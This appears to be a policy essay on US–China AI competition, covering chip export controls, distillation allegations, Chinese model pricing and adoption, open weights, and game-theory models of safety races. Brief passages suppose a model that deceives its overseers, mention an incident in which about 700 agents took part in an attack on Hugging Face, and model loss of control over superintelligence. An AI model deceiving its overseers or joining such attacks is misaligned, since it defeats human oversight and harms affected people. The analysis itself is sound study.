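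China's indirect access to American chips became a political issue because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. A few days later, on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department issued its new rule.

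The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them, which would be a tiny cluster for a frontier developer. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites.

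Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think diversion is likely. American companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their own chip imports.

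The bureau justified the rule on the grounds that China could use advanced AI to develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage, and called it "a logical extension of existing controls". Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is the least certain part of the cycle, because a government might close such a loophole whether or not Chinese models were improving. Some American officials also take Chinese success as proof that the controls leak and need tightening, while others take it as proof that the controls do not work and should be dropped.

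### How far behind Chinese chips are

Researchers usually compare the computing power of data centres in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at low-precision arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure ignores memory, software and reliability, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips.

Even so, the gap is enormous. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 had nearly 1.2 million. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 by early 2028. But Epoch's records show that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.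 If that continued, the largest would have about five million in early 2028, and Horinger would have less than 3 percent of that. Shortages of grid connections and money could slow American construction well before then, and China could build a larger site elsewhere.

Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. Washington restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but Chinese production should reduce that to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these changes would reduce its advantage in total computing power produced from a little over 200 times to about 100. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically,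 but its first AI chip of that kind is not due until 2030.

Software holds Chinese chips back too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as bug-prone and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's CUDA, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek ran into these problems in 2025, when it tried to use Huawei chips for its next model and training fell behind schedule, SemiAnalysis reported. It was still using mostly Western hardware to answer users at the time.

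That has begun to change. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, and published the code it uses to run the model on them. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because the work divides into many separate requests and a fault spoils only a few answers. The published code also helps with the software problem, since other companies can now start from something that works.

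Evidence on training is weaker. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese companies can already train very large models without Nvidia, though perhaps at much greater cost. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American limits. That may one day be a fair description of the quality of a single large system, but it is far from true of the number of chips.

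The shortage has also made Chinese engineers use chips more efficiently. SemiAnalysis gives two examples. A chip must read the model's weights from memory to write each token, so developers group many users' requests into a large batch so that each reading serves the whole batch. They also use different chips for processing prompts, which needs fast arithmetic, and writing answers, which needs fast memory. American companies use such methods too, but a company with too few chips has more reason to perfect them.

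### The argument over distillation

Chinese developers can also save computing power by learning from American models. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers use the results to train a "student". A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can get repeated use from one expensive query. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers also warned that too much distillation could discourage original research.

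In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an "industrial scale". The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often sent through intermediaries that hid their origin. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

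China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models too, and accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a "computing power monopoly". It also promised countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese firms. Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating at talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

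Much of this defence does not address the complaint. The American agencies accept that distillation is generally legitimate but object to companies disguising their identity and breaking the terms under which OpenAI and Anthropic sell access. But breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime, and the ministry is right that many developers train on other companies' outputs.

Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

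The agencies show that the practice is widespread, but not how much of any model's performance comes from it. Billions of tokens is small compared with the trillions used in a frontier model's initial training, but a few thousand good examples can noticeably improve a model at the end of training, so we can't tell from the volume how much the practice helped. Some of the agencies' details are also doubtful. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after the original R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, and older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, for the original.

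Distillation probably helps a good deal to keep Chinese models close behind American ones, especially at coding and multi-step tasks, which the agencies list repeatedly. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because a developer still needs a strong model of its own to train on the American models' answers, and the chips to train and run it. Chinese companies have also published many efficiency methods that nobody could have extracted from an American chatbot.

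Distillation complicates chip controls because Chinese companies can use it to turn American computing power into training data without importing or renting chips. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers also use distillation, based on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The chip shortage makes the practice more attractive, and the United States is now responding by restricting access to models as well as chips.

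### The best case for controls, and against them

The argument for controls starts with China's limited chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029, and Chinese companies could use them to build some of the world's largest data centres. The companies that use the chips evidently think they matter. DeepSeek's founder has named the chip bans as his main problem, and Chinese companies asked for twice as many H200s as Beijing would allow.

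Supporters add that a lead is useful for safety. Suppose an American company finds that its new model deceives its overseers. If the nearest Chinese developer is a year behind, the company can spend six months on the problem and still be first. If the lead is only three months, the company will feel pressure to release the model anyway. Controls could give the company more time without any agreement with Beijing.

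The chip controls have so far cost American industry little. Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter without relying on sales to China.

Critics reply that controls solve Huawei's hardest commercial problem, persuading customers to accept an inferior product. Developers who have no alternative write software for Huawei's chips and report faults, and each improvement makes the next customer easier to win. An American ban can slow China while it lasts, but the Chinese industry it helps create will remain after it ends. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that political support for that industry already persists even when American chips are on offer. However, Chinese leaders wanted chip independence long before 2022. The state set up its first large national chip fund in 2014, so the controls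 sped up an existing policy.

American chip controls have also increased distrust. A Chinese official can reasonably see limits on the country's computing power as an attempt to limit its economy, since hospitals and factories need the same chips as weapons laboratories. China used its industrial materials as leverage to reopen H20 sales, which shows that it can retaliate where America is weak. Safety would suffer if the resulting hostility kept the two governments from warning each other about dangerous models. But the damage has limits, since China's commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI in the same statement that threatened countermeasures.

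The evidence so far on computing power favours the controls' supporters. China has far less of it than it would have with free access to Nvidia's chips, and its own production will not make up the difference before 2028. The evidence on model quality favours the critics. China's lag has stayed around half a year despite a seven-to-one American advantage in new computing power, so the controls have delayed China less than their supporters hoped. The lag could grow if progress comes to depend more on the quantity of chips, for example because companies run millions of AI agents to do research.

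### Measurements that would decide it

The new rule's effects should help show how important rented foreign chips have been to Chinese developers. If they have been important, the lag should grow during 2027, after the February deadline. If it is still about six months at the end of the year, controls on computing power are doing little to slow Chinese models. But American companies are also trying to block distillation, which could widen the lag too. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by comparing Chinese companies that rented many chips abroad with those that relied more on American models' answers.

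The best indicator of China's self-reliance is which chips its companies buy when they have a choice. Beijing's import limits currently hide their preferences. If Beijing lifted the limits and companies kept ordering Huawei chips, China would have a real substitute, and American controls would have lost most of their force. It would also be significant if a Chinese developer trained a model near the frontier entirely on domestic chips and published enough detail for others to check.

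Whether chip controls preserve time for safety depends on how American companies use their lead. Researchers could record how long each company holds back a finished model for testing, and whether it waits longer when Chinese rivals are further behind. If companies release models as quickly as they can regardless of the gap, the controls do not preserve time for safety, even if they preserve American leadership.

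Better data on computing power should come first. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses American chips unless the companies that supply computing power identify their customers. According to Tang, the November rule now requires this of overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Chips inside China will remain harder to count, but by spring 2027 American officials should have a much clearer idea of how many chips Chinese companies have been renting abroad.

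## What the competition has improved

Customers have gained the most from the rivalry so far. A company that trails in quality can still win users by charging less, publishing its models' weights or serving people whom the leaders neglect. Chinese developers have done all three. In response, the leaders may have to cut prices or improve their products. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry, so only part of the improvement is due to rivalry between the two countries.

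### What an ordinary task costs

Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is a third less than the $3 and $15 listed for Kimi K3 in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained*. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed American model, costs twice as much as K3.1 Pro, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same.

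Suppose a lawyer wants a 1,500-word summary of a 30,000-word contract. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the model reads about 40,000 tokens and writes about 2,000. On Kimi, reading the contract costs 8 cents (40,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000) and writing the summary costs 2 cents.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the summary | Score on Artificial Analysis' new index |
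|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | $2 / $10 | $0.10 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (American, closed) | $2 / $10 | $0.10 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (American, closed) | $4 / $20 | $0.20 | 58 |

Whether Kimi and Opus have similar abilities depends on the test. When Kimi came out, they scored 55 and 58, but four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index, on which the gap was 12 points. Kimi's lower price may also save less than it seems to, because many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for it as output. If Kimi wrote 10,000 more tokens than Opus about the same contract, the two would cost the same. Differences of that size occur on hard tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per test task, compared with 26,000 for the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights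 model* (2026).

The savings are clearer for easy work. In August, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Z.ai charges 15 cents and 50 cents per million tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. At those prices, the contract summary would cost less than one cent.

American prices have also fallen. By Nolan's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $5 per million tokens in August, so OpenAI may have cut the price of its Sol models partly because of Kimi. But OpenAI has since introduced a more expensive model, Astra, and Sol is no longer its best. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month among customers of Ramp, a business-spending company. The average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. The new competitor Kharazian expects to push prices down further, SpaceXAI,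 is American.

Cheap Chinese models are a more reliable benefit if their prices cover the cost of running them. DeepSeek's accounts for the first seven months of 2026, which Nolan summarises, suggest that its prices did. The company had a gross margin of 82.9 percent on selling access to its models, so each dollar of sales cost it about 17 cents to provide. It still lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million, because gross margin leaves out costs such as research, which investors were covering. Cheap state-backed electricity or premises could make the margin look better than it is, and other Chinese developers may be less profitable. If investors stopped funding DeepSeek, customers could keep using the published weights, but they might have to wait a long time for a better model.

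### Who uses Chinese models

American companies use Chinese models a good deal but spend little on them. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), based partly on a survey of nearly 400 American executives, found that open-weight models accounted for 19 percent of use and 4 percent of spending. 岳 (2026) reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* that Chinese models received 89 percent of the open-model money, which is about 3.6 percent of all spending on models. The difference between use and spending is mostly due to price, since open models cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, compared with 70 cents for closed ones. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows a similar pattern. In June, open-weight models handled 29 percent of the tokens that passed through Vercel's service but accounted for less than 4 percent of the spending.

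Chinese models handled 55 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of November. Park reports in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%* that American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in early 2025 and 46 percent in the peak week of 2026. But developers use OpenRouter to compare models, so they are more likely than most to try a cheap one. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* counts companies instead of tokens. In June, 5.8 percent of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open and Chinese models, and 96.4 percent of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. In August, Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) reported that businesses seldom used open-weight models, though several executives said they were experimenting with them.

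A company that uses AI heavily can save a lot by switching to Chinese models. Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 employees, was spending more on AI than on salaries. It moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June and says that the cost of running its models fell by about 95 percent, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending while its usage kept growing. Such savings may be unusual. Ramp found that AI costs were rising at companies using platforms that offer cheap models. Their median spending in June was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that paid for AI. They seem to use the cheap models to do more work rather than to cut their bills.

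Open weights also let customers with specialised needs retrain a model on their own data. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document review that it used to do with Claude. The legal technology company Harvey, which OpenAI helped fund, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3 and says Tenet beats Claude Fable 5 at complex legal work. American developers have responded. In July Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model designed for this kind of customisation, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

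There is less evidence from developing countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters more where an American subscription costs a large part of a monthly wage. It was also popular in Cuba and Iran, where American companies offer little or no service. The estimate does not show how much the technology has helped these neglected users. Copies of open-weight models that people run privately are also very hard to count.

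Having both American and Chinese models to choose from reduces the political risk of relying on either country's, and without the Chinese models many customers would have only American ones. The American government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5 on national security grounds, so a business abroad that relied on it would have had to find a substitute. Building on Kimi is also risky for an American company, because Washington accuses its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Fable, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of more sanctions to protect American intellectual property (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*). A downloaded model keeps working after a diplomatic quarrel, but Washington could make it illegal to use, and Moonshot could stop publishing new ones.

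### Methods that others have copied

Chinese laboratories have also published ways of doing more with less computing power. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model in May 2024. As a language model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. With a long document, this store can fill a chip's fast memory, so the chip can serve fewer users at once. DeepSeek's method compresses the keys and values for each token into a much shorter list of numbers. The company reported that this made the store 93 percent smaller than in its previous large model. The French developer Mistral later used the same method in its Large 3 model.

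The other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes it cheaper to train a model by trial and error. The usual approach needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good each answer was likely to be. In February 2024 DeepSeek proposed having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers with each other. Each answer's score, or advantage, is:

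advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used GRPO for its Tülu 3.1 model in 2025, and Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model.

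Both methods built on American research. GRPO simplifies a technique that OpenAI published in 2017, and DeepSeek's form of attention modifies a design from Google. DeepSeek had commercial reasons to publish its methods, since outside engineers who know them can improve the software that runs its models. Publication still benefits other countries, because a laboratory with few chips can use the methods for free, but the methods also make dangerous abilities cheaper to build.

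### Open weights and safety standards

Washington was able to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 because Anthropic controls who uses the model. No government could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been on the download site Hugging Face since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that public weights can already be useful to hackers.

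Moonshot tried to reduce this danger before publishing the model. It removed cybersecurity material from part of the training data and from the reinforcement learning exercises. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). The model kept most of the ability, and a skilled user could retrain it to recover some of the rest. But Kimi still scored 65.7 percent on a test of work in a computer terminal, almost level with Opus 5.5 at 66.4. A developer can therefore remove some hacking skill without ruining a model for ordinary programming or noticeably affecting tasks such as summarising a contract.

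The case for publishing model weights is strong for everyday work but weakens as models get better at hacking, because most customers who benefit from open weights don't need that ability. Closed models are not automatically safe either. About 700 agents took part in a seven-day attack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models, according to an independent review that Nolan describes. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and published its own account. Chinese developers can learn from these reports without suffering a similar failure, and American developers would benefit in the same way if Chinese companies published reports on their own incidents.

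It is much less clear that rivalry has raised safety standards in general. The leading American developers publish long reports on how they test new models for dangerous abilities, along with policies on the safeguards they will use. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, graded eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. China's Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies xAI and Meta also got a D. The main divide was therefore between three American companies and the other five, rather than between the two countries. The grades are a year old and depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they may not fully reflect unpublished testing.

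If competition were improving safety, companies would be winning customers by publishing better test results. Companies can compete on price much more easily, because buyers see it on every bill but may never notice a missing safety test. Moonshot's removal of hacking data is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the company may have acted to avoid American sanctions or because it worried about misuse. Competition can also lead companies to weaken their safety commitments to keep up.

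### Competing on products, cooperating on safeguards

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Daniel Castro (2025) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that the two countries can keep the benefits of competition while working together on its worst dangers. He calls the contest to build better AI "natural and healthy" and separates local failures from those that cross borders. If a self-driving car crashes in Shenzhen, Chinese regulators can deal with it. A model that helps someone design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere, so neither country gains when the other handles it badly.

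Castro proposes that researchers exchange incident reports, compare testing methods, and hold joint exercises in which they try to make models do dangerous things. They could also study how to stop people from modifying a model to get around its safeguards, which is the main weakness of open weights. He does not want shared laws. As a precedent, he cites American and Soviet scientists who worked together during the Cold War to secure nuclear material and make reactors safer while their governments remained rivals.

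His proposals would cost companies little and leave them free to undercut each other on price. But he goes too far in claiming that "none of this work requires trust". If a joint exercise found a new way to make a model write malicious code, both teams would learn it, and each government would have to trust the other not to pass it to its hackers.

Safeguards can also lose a company customers. When Moonshot removed hacking data, Kimi became less useful to security companies that look for flaws in order to fix them, and a competitor that kept the data could win their business. Castro's approach is therefore most promising for incident reports and testing methods, which companies can share without giving up customers. It would be harder to get companies to withhold abilities that customers will pay for, because each would want assurance that its competitors were doing the same.

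## How racing can lead both sides to neglect safety

Two rivals can both want to be careful with a dangerous technology and still skip precautions, because each expects the other to do so. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, fear of losing can make a race dangerous. Trust between the rivals is enough to prevent this in some models but makes no difference in others.

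### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China can each either hold back until safety work has caught up, or race. In the tables below, the first number is the American result, the second is the Chinese one, and higher is better. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

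The United States gets one more point by racing, whatever China does. China is in the same position, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not help, because even an American president who was certain that China would hold back would do better by racing.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone:

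| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that a country racing alone now gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a catastrophe would ruin it too. Each country now does best by copying the other. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and racing is worth 2, so it should hold back whenever p is above one half. Making each side more confident that the other will hold back can therefore move both from racing to restraint, and neither would then have a reason to go back. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence doesn't help unless the payoffs also change, for example through a penalty for racing.

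Public statements are a poor guide to which game the two countries are playing. In either game, both sides prefer joint restraint to joint racing, so a leader could sincerely call for restraint. The games differ in what each side would do once it was sure the other would hold back.

### The first model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, introduced the model that most later ones are based on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

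The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, e is 1, and both know that the leader is 0.3 ahead. The second team has nothing to lose, so it would drop all its precautions if that could let it win. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. A leader who was a full point ahead could take every precaution and still win, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

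The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because it helps teams judge when cutting corners on safety might help them. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot judge this. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners. If they know everyone's, a leader with a close rival does so too. But knowing everyone's capabilities is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own, when enmity is low and capability matters little.

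Adding teams usually increases the danger. A team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins, which happens on average one time in five with five teams and one time in two with two. With more teams, it is also more likely that another team is close behind the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams neglect precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

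The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ for AI. But in this model, having more developers would increase the danger, even though it lowers prices for customers. That matters for the United States and China, which have several frontier companies between them and dozens of followers.

### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

In that first model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between states in which a higher score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on a quantity called decisiveness, written m. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 55 percent when m is 1 and 88 percent when m is 10.

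States take more care when decisiveness (m) is low, because cutting corners would then do little to help them win. Low decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to race, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. At an m of about 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning.

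The researchers illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but offered no proof. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was public proof of a small Soviet lead. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed in the American satellite programme, but he now did, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases show that the model's mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and each race had many other causes.

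Public AI benchmark scores put Chinese companies about half a year behind American ones. The effect of knowing this depends on how decisive people think half a year is. A visible, close rival is most dangerous when American officials believe that a lead of a few months could settle the contest for good. If they expect a long commercial competition instead, they have much less reason to cut corners on safety.

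Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, since both American and Chinese companies release models. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but is only partly protected by them, because its rival may still be careless. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses up to 45 percent less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

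A bigger lead can also increase the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a larger gap raises the risk when the two sides are very hostile, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. This complicates the argument that American chip controls gain time for safety, because the controls might let American companies be more careful but also make a hostile Chinese government more willing to take risks. *The IAEA Solution* models a different way to use a lead, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

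### When restraint serves a country's own interest

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) dropped that assumption and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers.

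Their key variable is C, the cost of losing control compared with the benefit of a safe win. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good. When the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the outcome is fairly predictable, the paper's formulas give three results:

- **C below about 1.6:** Each state races whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
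- **C between about 1.6 and 8.9:** Each state does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt.
- **C above about 8.9:** Each state pauses even if the other races.

The same two countries can therefore move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt by taking the danger more seriously, even if they become no friendlier. Greater technological uncertainty also helps, because racing then offers a smaller chance of winning. If the measure of uncertainty doubles, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

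When one state is ahead, the two have different incentives. Suppose the leader would win an even contest 88 percent of the time. The leader pauses once C passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, hoping to overtake while the leader waits. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". American opponents of a pause fear this outcome most, and in this model it can happen, but only when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

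Anyone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction would probably set C far above 9, and under the model, both countries should then stop. They have not stopped, which suggests that their leaders doubt either that superintelligence is close or that the danger is so large.

The paper makes pausing look somewhat better than it is. In its model, if both states pause, one of them can still build superintelligence without risk, but in reality safety research might take decades or fail. The evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is also thin. It includes open letters, polls of Americans and Joe Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

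### Racing and pacing over time

In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel, the rivals choose only once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a model that allows for this. Its players are two profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

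At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. The firms face no danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once it rises above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a continuing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard may grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

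Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate r. They can "pace", meaning they advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

Take g = 0.4, α = 0.10, β = 0.04 and r = 0.10, and let a unit of time be a year. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. The value of each path to a firm, as a multiple of its starting annual profit, is:

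joint pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ 0.076 ≈ 13.2

joint racing = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 ÷ (0.04 + λ)

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13.2 | 16.7 | Racing |
| 0.036 | 13.2 | 13.2 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 13.2 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.07 | 13.2 | 9.1 | Pacing |

The last column covers equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. The first boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.036, and the second is (1 − g)α = 0.06. When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

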